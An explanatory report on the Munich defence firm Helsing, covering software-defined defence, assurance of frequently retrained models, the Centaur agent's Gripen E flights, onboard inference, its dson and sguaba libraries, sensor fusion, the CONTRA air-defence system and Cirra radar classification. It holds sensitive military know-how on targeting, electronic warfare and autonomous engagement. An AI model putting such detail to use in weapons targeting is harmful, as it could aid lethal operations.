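# Helsing's military AI: onboard computing, sensor fusion and software-defined defence

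## What is Helsing, and what does it mean by software-defined defence?

Helsing is a Munich defence company that writes machine-learning software for military aircraft, drones and underwater sensors, and now builds some of the machines too. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021. Reil, a computational biologist, had run a games company. Scherf had been a McKinsey partner and had worked at the German defence ministry, and Köhler is a machine-learning engineer. They first worked on software for weapons that armies already had, such as artillery and helicopters. According to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, Köhler told reporters at a July 2025 press day that the war in Ukraine turned them towards drones, which factories can produce fast and in large numbers. Investors valued the company at $18 billion in July 2026.

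Helsing (2025) lists six main products in a fact sheet. Altra links reconnaissance drones and other sensors to weapons on land. The HX-2 is a 12-kilogram strike drone. Cirra analyses radar signals for electronic warfare, and Centaur flies combat aircraft. Lura picks out ships and submarines from underwater sound, which the SG-1 Fathom, a small glider, can collect. The fact sheet also introduced the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet of about four tonnes. The newest product is Clarity, a platform of AI agents for detecting and allocating targets, which Helsing presented in Berlin on 11 November 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026).

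The flight of a strike drone illustrates most of the terms used in this report. The operator sees the drone's video and sends it commands over a data link, a radio connection that an enemy can jam. Jamming is part of electronic warfare (EW), which means detecting, blocking and deceiving an opponent's radar, radio and navigation signals while protecting one's own. An emitter is a source of such signals, usually an air-defence radar. Midcourse navigation gets the drone to the target area, without satellite navigation if necessary, and terminal guidance steers it automatically in the last seconds before impact. Edge AI, or onboard inference, means running a trained model on the drone itself rather than on a distant server. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of which objects are present and where they are. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack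 and "on the loop" if they supervise and can step in. Assurance is the testing and evidence that show a system is safe and fit for use.

### The argument

Software-defined defence is the idea that a military system's abilities should come mainly from software that its owner can change often after the hardware enters service. Helsing did not invent it. An American version appeared in "Software-Defined Warfare", a report by Nand Mulchandani and Jack Shanahan. *The Drive for Digital Transformation in Defence*, from Digital Economy Dispatches, singled out that report among new views of how armed forces should digitise. In Europe, Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) developed the concept in *Software-defined Defence*, a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. It describes a change in how hardware and software together produce military advantage, with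 forces organised around data, modular weapons built around software, and humans at the centre of the design. Helsing cites the paper as background to its own.

At the press day, Scherf and Reil called their version "inverting the capability triangle". Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) reports that they described traditional defence companies as building very complex platforms, with some software on top in a supporting role. Scherf and Reil want sensors and autonomy to produce the effect and the speed, with a simple platform to carry them. Reporters saw a Helsing drone's frame, which takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting motors or electronics.

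The case behind the slogan has four steps:

1. Separate the software from the hardware. Engineers fix the interface between the two and then change the software on its own schedule, because a new airframe takes years and new code does not.
2. Run the same software on many machines. Helsing writes this as "1:N". Köhler's example was the program that runs the company's trained models, which is the same in its Eurofighter work and on a small drone.
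3. Bring data back from use. The software records what happened in operation, including conditions for which nobody had tested it.
4. Update often, so that an enemy's countermeasure works only for a short time.

Simon Brünjes, who is responsible for Helsing's drone operations in Ukraine, told Ukrinform that battlefield conditions there change about every two weeks. At that pace, they would change about a dozen times while an update waited six months for approval.

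Helsing had argued much of this in *Lessons from Ukraine*, a blog post written after the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. The post draws four lessons. An army that moves fastest from detecting a target to firing on it can beat a larger one. Every digital measure brings a digital countermeasure, so armies must close gaps in their capabilities within "days, not years". Software saves artillery shells. And young companies, in partnership with established ones, now matter to the outcome. The main example is GIS Arta, a program that Ukrainian forces use to match guns to targets. According to the post, it cut the targeting cycle from 20 minutes to less than one.

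That is good evidence for connecting guns and observers by software, but weaker evidence for Helsing's own business, since the post credits the gain to plug-and-play connections rather than machine learning. The post also claims, without a source, that AI on small, agile platforms has a 10:1 advantage over static mass. Mike Wilmot, who leads Helsing's land business in Britain, reworked the text about half a year later in Wavell Room's *AI on the Battlefield*. He left out the ratio and the promise of "days", and he described speed as multiplied by mass instead of calling it the new mass.

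### Approving a system that keeps changing

Under the usual rules, a buyer tests hardware and software together as a complete system, approves it, and expects little to change until a mid-life upgrade perhaps ten years later. If the software changes every two weeks, the approval soon no longer covers the system in use. This is the hardest practical problem in software-defined defence, and Helsing addressed it in a 13-page white paper, *Software-defined assurance* (2024).

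Helsing proposes to repeat the approval process after deployment. The software records how it performed in the field and where it met conditions it wasn't approved for, and engineers use both in the next round of approval. In each round, they can gather evidence for only the next place and task. A drone might enter service over open farmland in summer, then over snow once someone has tested it there. Helsing contrasts this with trying to cover every possible use at once and then excluding whatever the testers left out.

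The savings from one version to the next come from reusing the hardware interface and the test material. As long as the interface stays the same, engineers can test new software separately from the hardware, automatically and at a scale limited only by the cost of computing, on a mix of real, altered and artificial data. They test the complete machine when they need to, for instance after a hardware change. They also reuse simulators, datasets and operational design domains, which are written definitions of the conditions in which a system has to work. Engineers rerun the old tests on each new version at low cost, rather than relying on the previous version's results, and add what they learned from the last deployment. The same infrastructure would block the release of any version that had not met its requirements.

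Simulation also has to cover systems that work together. The number of possible interactions grows combinatorially as an army connects more drones, sensors and weapons, and Helsing argues that nobody can write requirements for all of them. It proposes testing the whole group in many simulated situations and measuring what happens.

AI components need different evidence. DO-178C, the most widely used standard for aviation software, was developed when people wrote all code by hand, and some of its checks make sense only for such code. One is code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. A neural network runs the same few routines on every input, and its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, so full coverage proves very little. Helsing would keep the requirements that apply however the software was made, replace those that assume hand-written code, and leave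 room for methods that do not exist yet. It acknowledges a gap in this plan, because defence standards that grew out of hardware handle retraining badly, and so do civilian ones. Helsing praises the AI concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, but that paper does not cover feeding new data quickly into a military system.

The proposal gives the least detail on how to show that a retrained model is reliable. A programmer who edits one function can often show that the rest of the code behaves as before, but retraining can change a whole model, which may get worse at something nobody meant to change. Rerunning a large set of tests will catch this only to the extent that the tests resemble the war, and if the war changes every two weeks, the tests become outdated along with the model. Helsing wants buyers to weigh speed against reliability openly, instead of taking what it calls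 "an all (peacetime) or nothing (wartime) approach". It does not say how much evidence a retrained model needs before it may return to service. It leaves that to new standards, with one or two large programmes as pathfinders.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The best public trial of quick integration took place over the Baltic Sea. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter and an investor in Helsing, flew a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur in control. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project. The scenario was combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fight by radar at distances of up to 100 kilometres. Saab (2025) reports that Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, and the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and switched off the command-and-control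 data to test whether Centaur could cope. Helsing (2025) adds in its press release that a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Centaur learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. It fights copies of itself in a simulator, and when one copy finds a better move, that move becomes the baseline for the next round. Antoine Bordes, then Helsing's head of AI, estimated that the agent on board had gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours of computing. A month later, the company said it could gain a million flight hours in 72 hours. An experienced pilot retires with about 5,000 flight hours, so a million would equal 200 careers, but how much the agent learns from them depends on how accurate the simulator is.

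Integration was quick. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, that the real work began in April and the jet took off eight weeks later. The aircraft's design explains much of this speed. Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen* explains that when one central computer holds the software for many aircraft systems, even a minor code change could affect something critical to safety, which often forces recertification. Johan Segertoft, now head of Saab's Gripen business, said in EDR Magazine's *Flexibility* that flight-critical code is permitted one error in 1,000 years of continuous running, and even that error must not cause a catastrophe.

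Saab keeps flight-critical code separate from tactical code. Saab's *Split Avionics Works* says that 10% of the code is flight-critical and the other 90% handles tactics. Engineers can add software to the tactical part, as they did with Centaur, without recertifying the rest.

The flights are therefore good evidence that an outside company can put a neural network into a modern fighter within weeks, provided that the aircraft's maker has already isolated the code that keeps it in the air. Saab had done so years before, since the Gripen E first flew in 2017. The flights are weaker evidence on assurance. The isolation protected the certified flight software, and nobody had to certify Centaur's tactical judgement because a pilot sat in the cockpit with the trigger and an off switch. Ukrinform reports that the results against the Gripen D are classified. Segertoft told Felstead that the jet was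 "not a test aircraft" and that Saab could deliver the same thing to a customer, whereas AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft. Both may be right if the software was standard and the airframe was one that Saab uses for trials.

By November 2026 Saab had AI agents of its own. AIN reports that they have flown on the Gripen E for around two years, while *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) dates the flights from 2025. Nilsson now says that the agents are ready for operational use and that the only hold-up is how fast the air force and FMV can absorb them, which might take months or "single digits of years". If he is right, the slow step is now customer acceptance rather than loading the software. AIN reports that Saab and Helsing are still developing Centaur together, while Felstead presents Saab's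 programme as a move on from the 2025 experiment. Either way, an aircraft that is open to Helsing's agent is also open to its rivals' agents, which is good for the air force but exposes Helsing to competition.

### Why Helsing began to build hardware

New capabilities are rarely this easy to integrate with older weapons. "Users demanded these capabilities faster than we could integrate them with existing systems," Scherf told reporters in Munich. He said integration was possible, but not as fast as Helsing thought necessary, so the company made its own hardware part of its strategy.

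Helsing first put its software on a flying-wing drone from the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy to create the HF-1. Ukraine had received 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025. Helsing then put the same software on the HX-2, a drone it designs and builds itself. Its factory in southern Germany was making more than 450 HX-2s a month at that time. Helsing also bought the light-aircraft maker Grob and set up a plant for underwater gliders in Plymouth, which it closed after losing a Royal Navy contract.

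Scherf's remark is important because it goes against the company's original pitch. Helsing had set out to improve the weapons that armies already own, and found that it could not do so fast enough. The idea of one code base for many machines still stands, since the software did move from the HF-1 to the HX-2, but both are simple drones. Scherf's experience gives European governments little reason to expect that the tanks, ships and jets they have today will improve as quickly as software does. Helsing probably had a commercial motive too, since a company with its own drone to sell does not have to wait for another manufacturer's upgrade schedule.

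### Objections, and the German contract

Saab and Helsing have thus partly conceded the objections about certification and old hardware. IISS (2023), a study of NATO and EU forces, broadens the point about old equipment, treating digitalisation as "an essential precursor" to software-defined defence. An army without modern networks and usable data cannot gain much from better algorithms. Wilmot replies for Helsing that AI can process information where the sensor collects it, so less of it has to cross a poor network.

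The other worry is dependence, because whoever can update a weapon remotely can also disable it. *The Shift Toward Software-Defined Weapons*, a Substack newsletter by wwdefcon, makes this point with the example of allied air forces that rely on American software updates for their F-35s. Helsing's financing makes ownership a more pressing question, because a company that pays to develop its own product has good reason to keep the rights to it. The founders say that companies like theirs put 30% to 40% of spending into research without waiting for a government contract, compared with around 3% at traditional contractors.

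In its white paper, Helsing warns of vendor lock-in, calls for open architectures, and says that the customer should own and control the data, simulators and models on which assurance depends, even where industry maintains them. There is now one case in practice. In June 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported that Germany was preparing a €580 million contract with Helsing for software to connect future combat aircraft, a remnant of the failed European fighter project FCAS. hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) reported that in November the company handed the source code of the core program, MissionOSBw, to the German procurement office BAAINBw. The office announced the handover under the title *Softwarekern in staatlicher Hand* (2026), "software core in state hands".

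With the source code, the state can inspect the program and, if it can find the engineers, maintain it or give the work to someone else. To retrain a machine-learning model, it would also need the training data and the tests. The founders also don't want a field of many equal suppliers. Köhler argued at the press day that Europe falls behind in AI because governments spread money across countries instead of picking champions. A government that follows that advice gets a stronger supplier but has less bargaining power over it.

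Germany has so far hedged its purchase of strike drones. In February 2026, the parliament's budget committee approved seven-year framework agreements with Helsing and its competitor Stark, each initially worth about €269 million (DroneXL, 2026). The committee capped each contract at €1 billion unless parliament approves more, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).

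The defence ministry wanted an innovation clause to keep the drones state of the art for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army* reports that only some of the drones go straight to the troops, while most stay with the manufacturers at first so their software and hardware can be changed continuously. This is close to what Helsing has been asking for, though the need for hardware changes implies that software alone will not keep a drone current.

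None of this has yet had to work at scale. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the HX-2 completed trials with live warheads in November 2026, but that firm orders still covered only qualification, the formal proof that a weapon meets its requirements. The German armed forces are putting the drone through a conventional approval before they buy it in quantity. The innovation clause can keep pace with a battlefield that changes every two weeks only if Helsing doesn't have to repeat too much of that approval after each update.

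## How does Helsing's software run on board and combine data over poor links?

A reconnaissance drone can send its video to a large computer on the ground, or carry a small computer and send only what that computer finds. Helsing's products tend to use the second arrangement, mainly because of the radio link. Compressed video needs a few megabits per second, whereas a message with an object's type, position and time of sighting fits into a few hundred bytes, so a link too slow for video can still carry it. Running the model on board also avoids the delay of a round trip to the ground, and the model keeps working when jamming cuts the link. Sending less also makes the drone harder to find. Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons That Transfer*, a study for the Dutch army, warn that opponents locate and attack units that do not control their radio emissions.

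The disadvantage of running software on board is that a small drone has little room or power for a computer. It also has only its own sensor data unless other machines share theirs.

### Node Computing

*Node Computing*, the first post on Helsing's engineering blog, describes the design its engineers aim for. The author, Helsing's chief technology officer, criticizes both of the usual approaches. Complex systems that depend on a central cloud collapse when the network becomes unstable, while machines that compute only for themselves cannot coordinate or benefit from what others have learned.

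Node Computing combines the two. A node is any machine that holds data and can compute, from a chip in a drone to a large group of servers. Nodes exchange both data and the programs and models that process it, so the network can place each piece of software where it is most useful. Over a good link, a drone might send full video to a command post for a larger model to analyse. As the link gets worse, the drone's own model takes over the analysis and the drone sends less detail, perhaps a still image and later only a label and a position. Helsing wants the network to make these changes automatically.

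Messages in such a network arrive late and in the wrong order. Suppose a drone reports a vehicle on a bridge at 10:02 and in a wood at 10:05, and the second report arrives first. A program that used the last report to arrive would wrongly record the vehicle as back on the bridge. The software has to sort reports by when the drone made them, and sometimes revise a conclusion it reached before a late report arrived.

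When bandwidth is short, nodes should first send the data with the greatest expected value to the whole network, so somebody has to define value. Nodes also receive software updates at different times, so a drone running last month's version must still be able to read messages from a command post running today's. If Helsing updates its software as often as it wants to, such mismatches will be constant. Auditors need logs that record where each piece of information came from and what the system and its users did with it. To judge a decision fairly, they would also need a record of what information the node had at the time, since better information may have reached it an hour later.

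Independent analysts support the basic idea. Sweijs and colleagues point out that servers, data links and operators' terminals are targets, and they recommend a distributed system with enough independent computing capacity. Yet the best-documented system they discuss, Ukraine's DELTA, is cloud-based. It combines data from many kinds of sensors into a shared picture, and they credit this kind of software with speeding up artillery fire about as much as Helsing's blog claimed for GIS Arta. So a central system can work in a major war while the links hold. Links can also be lost without jamming. The provider of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine relied on, restricted its use for offensive operations.

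### One inference engine

At the July 2025 press day, Köhler said that Helsing uses the same inference engine in its electronic-warfare work for the Eurofighter and in a small drone. An inference engine is a program that loads a trained model and runs it on a particular chip. According to Resilience Media, the founders added that Helsing's products for air, land and sea face very similar problems in storing data temporarily and coping with limited bandwidth.

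Helsing's products can share an engine without sharing a model, since a model for radar signals cannot recognise a truck in a video. Sharing the engine saves Helsing from writing and testing a new one for each product, although a flaw in it would also appear in every product. Köhler was comparing a drone already in production with jet software still in development. Four months later, Helsing (2025) announced a contract that gives it and Saab three years to integrate Cirra, Helsing's radar-analysis software, into the Eurofighter's sensor suite.

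### Recognising objects with a small computer

Helsing's *Towards cutting-edge object detection systems for defence applications* explains what the company wanted from its models early on. The post is undated but probably from 2022 or early 2023, since it describes a 2022 detector as new. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Two-stage detectors first pick out promising regions and then classify them. One-stage detectors do both at once, which makes them faster and better suited to video.

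Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, which summarizes precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. A detector in use has only one threshold, and two detectors with the same average precision can perform very differently at that threshold. Helsing notes that some uses require almost no false alarms, while others allow no misses.

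The trade-off is harder for rare objects. A drone might pass over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks. A detector that recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks will report 9 real tanks and about 20 false ones. That may be acceptable for a first search of an area, but it would be disastrous if a weapon acted on the list. The model also has few examples of rare objects to learn from. To address this, Helsing was researching artificial training data and loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training) that stop common objects from dominating.

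Later accounts describe parts of this programme in products. Shephard Media's *Helsing and General Dynamics detail AI for Bowman network* describes a 2024 trial with General Dynamics in which Helsing's software enabled an Ajax reconnaissance vehicle to detect, track and locate armoured vehicles automatically. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that the HX-2 finds a reported target by itself and then waits for the operator to confirm it. Köhler also said that the drone's software trains in a simulator that uses data from test flights. This training covers at least flying the drone, but he did not say how much of it is for recognising targets.

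There is less public evidence that Helsing has pursued two other aims. It wanted models that adapt to the available computing power, for instance by accepting a lower detection rate on a weaker chip, but it has not publicly linked this to a product. It also wanted models that learn during a mission. In the post, Helsing called offline retraining generally infeasible when a model meets conditions it was not trained for. The drone would have to collect new examples and retrain on its own small computer, which Helsing said would require fundamentally different models.

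Learning during a mission fits badly with the assurance plan Helsing published in 2024. Under that plan, engineers test every version before release, but a drone that retrains in flight runs a version nobody has tested. Köhler describes the HX-2 as learning between flights. He says Helsing has wrecked about 30 drones a week for some two years and fed the results into the simulator. This is slower than learning in flight, but engineers can check the new model before it flies.

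The post's last aim was a single model that takes input from several types of sensor. Helsing plans this kind of analysis for satellites it is developing with Loft Orbital. Janes reports that the software will analyse radar, optical, hyperspectral and radio data in orbit and on the ground. Helsing tested onboard AI on one of Loft's satellites in 2024. The test is evidence that models can run in orbit, but not yet that they can combine data from several sensors there.

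### Sharing records after a break in the link

If two machines lose contact while each keeps changing its own copy of shared data, the copies will differ. Helsing's open-source library dson, first released in July 2025, is designed to accept changes on every machine and reconcile them later. Refusing changes until the link returned would keep the copies identical, but nobody could record anything new in the meantime. The library implements a method from *DSON*, a 2022 paper by Rinberg, Solomon and colleagues.

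Computer scientists call this kind of structure a conflict-free replicated data type. It guarantees that copies that have received the same updates will be identical. Helsing's *DSON*, the blog post that introduced the library, compares three ways to keep copies consistent. In the first, machines send each operation, such as "insert this at position 5". These messages are small, but they must arrive reliably and in the right order, so undelivered ones pile up in memory during a long break in the connection. In the second, machines send their entire data every time, which copes with lost, repeated and reordered messages but uses far too much bandwidth. dson uses the third, sending deltas, which are small, self-contained updates that hold only what has changed and that the receiver can merge in the same way as a full copy.

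For example, if a drone and a command post share a record of one vehicle, dson tags every change to that record with a running number and the identifier of the machine that made it.

1. A labels the vehicle "truck" (tag A1) and sends this to B. Both now hold "truck", and both remember having seen A1.
2. The link fails. A flies closer and changes the label to "tank" (A2). Somebody at B, going by a phone call, changes it to "ambulance" (B1). Each change replaces A1.
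3. The link returns, and the machines exchange deltas. B has never seen A2, and A has never seen B1, so each adds the other's label. "Truck" does not come back, because both have seen A1 and dropped it.

Each machine now holds both entries, "tank" and "ambulance". dson leaves the application built on it, or a person, to choose between them. Keeping only the later entry would be easier but would hide a disagreement that somebody urgently needs to know about.

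If, in step 2, B instead deletes the record while A relabels it "tank", both machines hold the record with the label "tank" after the merge, because B has seen and removed A1 but has never seen A2. If A had changed nothing, the deletion would have taken effect. An update therefore overrides a simultaneous deletion. Two changes count as simultaneous if neither machine had received the other's change when it made its own, even if they happened an hour apart. Helsing reasons that a person who edits an item wants to keep it. This works well for the shopping list in Helsing's example and probably for most sightings, but it would be a nuisance if an automatic refresh from a drone restored a false sighting that an operator had deleted.

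Deletions leave no permanent marker, so the record-keeping grows with the current data rather than the full edit history, which helps on a small computer. The library does not include the networking that passes deltas between machines. Engineers have to add it, and the guarantee depends on their doing so correctly.

### Agreeing on where things are

A camera on a drone measures positions relative to the drone (ahead, right and down), while maps use north and east, or latitude and longitude. Helsing's *Sguaba* introduces another open-source library, which labels every position in a program with its coordinate system.

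If a drone heading east detects an object 100 metres ahead and 20 metres to its right, the object is 100 metres east and 20 metres south of the drone. If a programmer mistakes these figures for distances north and east, the software will place the object 100 metres north and 20 metres east of the drone. That is 120 metres too far north and 80 metres too far west, or √(120² + 80²) ≈ 144 metres from its true position.

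With sguaba, code that confuses the two coordinate systems does not compile, so the programmer finds the mistake before the drone flies. But the library cannot check the measurements. Converting between the systems requires the drone's position and heading, and the programmer has to state in the code that they are correct. A heading error of five degrees would still put this object about 9 metres off.

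Helsing says it uses sguaba and has found it "immensely useful" for eliminating errors. The company has not said which of its products contain sguaba or dson.

### From shared records to sensor fusion

These libraries don't handle the next step, sensor fusion, in which software decides whether two sightings are of the same object and, if so, merges them into a better estimate. The textbook method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. If a radar is accurate to 30 metres and a camera to 10, the camera's estimate gets nine times the weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 1/√(1/30² + 1/10²) ≈ 9.5 metres.

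The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If both reports contain the same observation from one drone, sent to the command post by different routes, the software counts it twice and underestimates the error in its result. This is a danger in a network whose nodes relay each other's data, and a good reason to record where each piece of information came from.

Matching the sightings is often harder. Two sightings 50 metres and a minute apart could be one moving vehicle or two parked ones. Helsing has not published its methods for either step, or how often its software merges two objects into one or counts one object twice.

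### Altra, SitaWare and ASGARD

Helsing says its Altra product brings these parts together on land. According to Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, Altra combines AI on the drones with networking that withstands poor links, and merges live data from drones, human spotters and other sources into one picture on ground stations and handheld devices. Barone (2026), in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, adds that the published design includes a "distributed data fabric" for narrow links. A library like dson would suit that purpose, but Helsing has not confirmed a connection.

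Most armies already have command software, so Altra has to work with it. In September 2025 Helsing partnered with the Danish company Systematic, whose SitaWare suite is used by more than 50 nations, according to Helsing's *Europe's tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025). In *DSEI 2025*, Rozouvan (2025) explains that Altra plans the mission for a group of drones, AI on the drones processes the sensor data in real time during the flight, and SitaWare passes the resulting picture up the chain of command. Higher headquarters can then work from findings instead of raw video.

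Maxwell Adams, a product director at Helsing, told Rozouvan that the combination was "10 times faster" than one operator flying one drone and reviewing the images after the mission. That is a slow baseline for a war in which software already links observers and guns within about a minute. Helsing also advertises Altra as a "10x force multiplier", a figure Barone considers hard to verify from open sources.

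The best outside evidence comes from the British Army's ASGARD project, a network that connects sensors to weapons and for which Helsing supplies Altra and the HX-2. *Helsing involved in British Army's ASGARD project to improve targeting* (Prus) reports that the Ministry of Defence awarded contracts in January 2025 and that soldiers had a prototype in Estonia four months later for the NATO exercise Hedgehog. *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports a senior British officer's statement that the digital targeting process used to take "hours or even days" and now takes "seconds or minutes". French and Estonian forces also used the network, and the commander of the Estonian Division said that its AI had sped up data processing.

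These statements come from users, so they are better evidence than a brochure, but they cover the whole network, and other companies provided much of the communications equipment. Ebbutt (2025), in *British Army's Project Asgard network enhancements revealed*, lists taller masts, better cables and reflectors that strengthen the signal in a chosen direction and screen the antenna from enemy sensors. A taller mast may improve a poor link as much as software does, and the published accounts do not separate the two effects. They also give no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the faster identifications were correct.

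### CONTRA

Helsing's most demanding use of sensor fusion is CONTRA, an air-defence system it presented in Berlin on 26 October 2026. CONTRA runs on Altra. It combines data from various manufacturers' radar, optical, infrared and acoustic sensors into one picture of the air and assigns interceptors to incoming drones and missiles. Helsing says the system can engage hundreds or thousands of targets at once and selects interceptions autonomously under human oversight (Safronov, 2026, *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*). Helsing also designed it to keep working through jamming, lost links and the failure of individual parts.

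Late messages are a much bigger problem in air defence than in a search for parked vehicles. An aircraft at 700 kilometres per hour covers almost 200 metres in a second, so a position report that arrives a second late is wrong by about that distance unless the software corrects for the delay. Air defence also depends more on links. Ground radar stations guide the jet-powered interceptor AD-1 Inferno through the middle part of its flight, and an onboard model cannot fully replace them because the interceptor carries no such radar.

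Linnemann (2026) reports in *CONTRA* that the system can reassign targets during an attack, and that an interceptor can turn round and try again if it misses. The shared picture must quickly show the miss, or a second interceptor may go after the same target while another target gets through. Helsing has signed a contract to supply CONTRA. At the launch, its interceptors were still in testing, and the AD-1's test flights were due to start in the following weeks.

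## How does Helsing apply machine learning to radar and underwater sound?

Helsing sells software for listening to radar signals, called Cirra, and to underwater sound, called Lura. An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect anything, and a ship's propeller makes noise as it turns, so the right receiver can pick up either one without transmitting.

### How an aircraft recognises a radar

A receiver on the aircraft measures the frequency and length of each incoming radar pulse and the time since the last one. It also measures, over several seconds, how often the radar's beam sweeps past. Software compares these values with a threat library, a table of every radar whose signals the air force has on record, and shows the pilot the closest match.

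In an invented example, the library has two entries. Radar A guides missiles, transmits at 9.0 to 9.1 gigahertz (GHz) and sends a pulse every 200 microseconds (µs). Radar B directs harbour traffic at 9.3 to 9.4 GHz, with a pulse every 500 µs. The library allows for small errors in the timing.

| Signal received | Library match | True source |
|---|---|---|
| 9.05 GHz, every 200 µs | Radar A | Radar A |
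| 9.35 GHz, every 490 µs | Radar B | Radar A after a software change |
| 9.60 GHz, every 300 µs | None | Radar A after another software change |

The second row is the dangerous case because the pilot sees the signal identified as a harmless radar. Widening radar A's entry to cover all three signals would make every harbour radar set off a missile warning, so the remedy is to record the new signal, work out what sent it and load a new library onto the aircraft. This process was tolerable when a radar's hardware fixed most of its signal and an entry stayed valid for years, but it is much less tolerable when the other side can change the signal by loading new software.

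However, physics limits how much a radar can change. A pulse takes 1,000 µs to reach an aircraft 150 kilometres away and return, so if a radar sends pulses much more often than that, it is hard to match each echo to its pulse. A radar searching a wide area has to spread its beam over the whole sky, while one guiding a missile has to keep returning its beam to a single aircraft. A model trained on many radars might learn such regularities and recognise them in a radar it wasn't trained on.

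### What Helsing says Cirra does

That is presumably the idea behind the slogan on Helsing's product page, *Cirra*: "Instead of pattern matching against known radar signatures, Cirra learns their language." Cirra uses deep learning to classify unfamiliar emitters and estimate their intent. Helsing does not define intent, but it is useful for a pilot to know whether a radar is searching, tracking the aircraft or guiding a missile towards it. The software runs on its own onboard computer, and an air force can add all or part of it to an existing electronic-warfare system.

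The second half of the product, Cirra Ground Station, works between flights. It organises the recorded signals, helps analysts refine their libraries and automatically tests new versions against historic, real and synthetic missions. This applies the repeated testing recommended in Helsing's assurance paper to radar. Cirra therefore still uses a library, although the slogan suggests otherwise.

Helsing has published no accuracy figure for Cirra, either for known radars or for unfamiliar ones.

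### Why unfamiliar signals are hard

Researchers have applied machine learning to radar signals since at least 2004. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (2026), a survey, cites a paper from that year that used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Recognising signals from a fixed list is easier than recognising signals outside it. According to *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026), existing systems typically rely on every possible class being known in advance, which is unrealistic given the enormous number of signal types and the chance that an intruder or adversary will appear.

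A model built on that assumption can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes they were trained on. If a model trained on three radars gives a signal raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the standard formula assigns about 94% to the first radar (e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94). This happens even if the signal comes from a fourth radar, because the formula has no "none of these" option.

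Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which deals with drones' radio signals, defines the task as naming known classes correctly and labelling everything else "unknown". As with object detectors, engineers have to set a threshold. If it is too lax, the system mistakes new radars for known ones, and if it is too strict, the pilot's display fills with unknowns.

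A pilot also needs more than the label "unknown" to decide whether to turn away. The method in the 2026 open-set paper classifies signals in stages, each depending on the one before. After training, it fits a statistical model of where known signals fall inside the network, which helps it detect outliers. Applied to radar, such a method might identify a signal as a tracking radar and then report that the type is new. This seems the most sensible reading of Helsing's claim to classify unknown emitters, since a model cannot name a type of radar that has no name yet. According to the paper, no earlier work had combined the two techniques for radio signals. Helsing may have done so privately, but there is no long public record of the method working for its customers to rely on.

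Training data are another difficulty. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) notes that developers have few or no labelled examples of unknown emitters, so ordinary supervised learning is unsuitable. It examines self-supervised learning, in which a model finds structure in unlabelled recordings. For Cirra, labels for intent are probably even scarcer than labels for radar types. Analysts can often identify a foreign radar's type later from a recording, but only the radar's crew knows for certain what they were doing at the time.

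Armed forces also avoid using their wartime settings where others can record them, so peacetime recordings leave out some of the signals that matter most. Synthetic missions can partly make up for this, but they include only changes that Helsing's engineers have thought of.

### The Eurofighter programme

Germany plans to put Cirra on the Eurofighter EK, a version of the jet for finding, jamming and attacking air-defence radars. The EK will replace the ageing Tornado ECR. The Cirra AI is one part of Arexis, Saab's suite of sensors and jammers. European Security & Defence (2023) reported in June that the German procurement office had selected Arexis for 15 aircraft. Helsing (2023) said at the time that its software would work out protective measures "in milliseconds" and that the upgrade would be complete by 2028.

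The budget committee approved the programme that autumn. Airbus (2023), which has to integrate all the equipment into the aircraft, gave 2030 as the date for NATO certification and said a start-up was contributing the AI. In March 2024, Airbus gave Saab a three-year integration contract of undisclosed value, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Saab had begun delivering equipment by May 2025, when Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the air force planned to introduce the jets from 2030.

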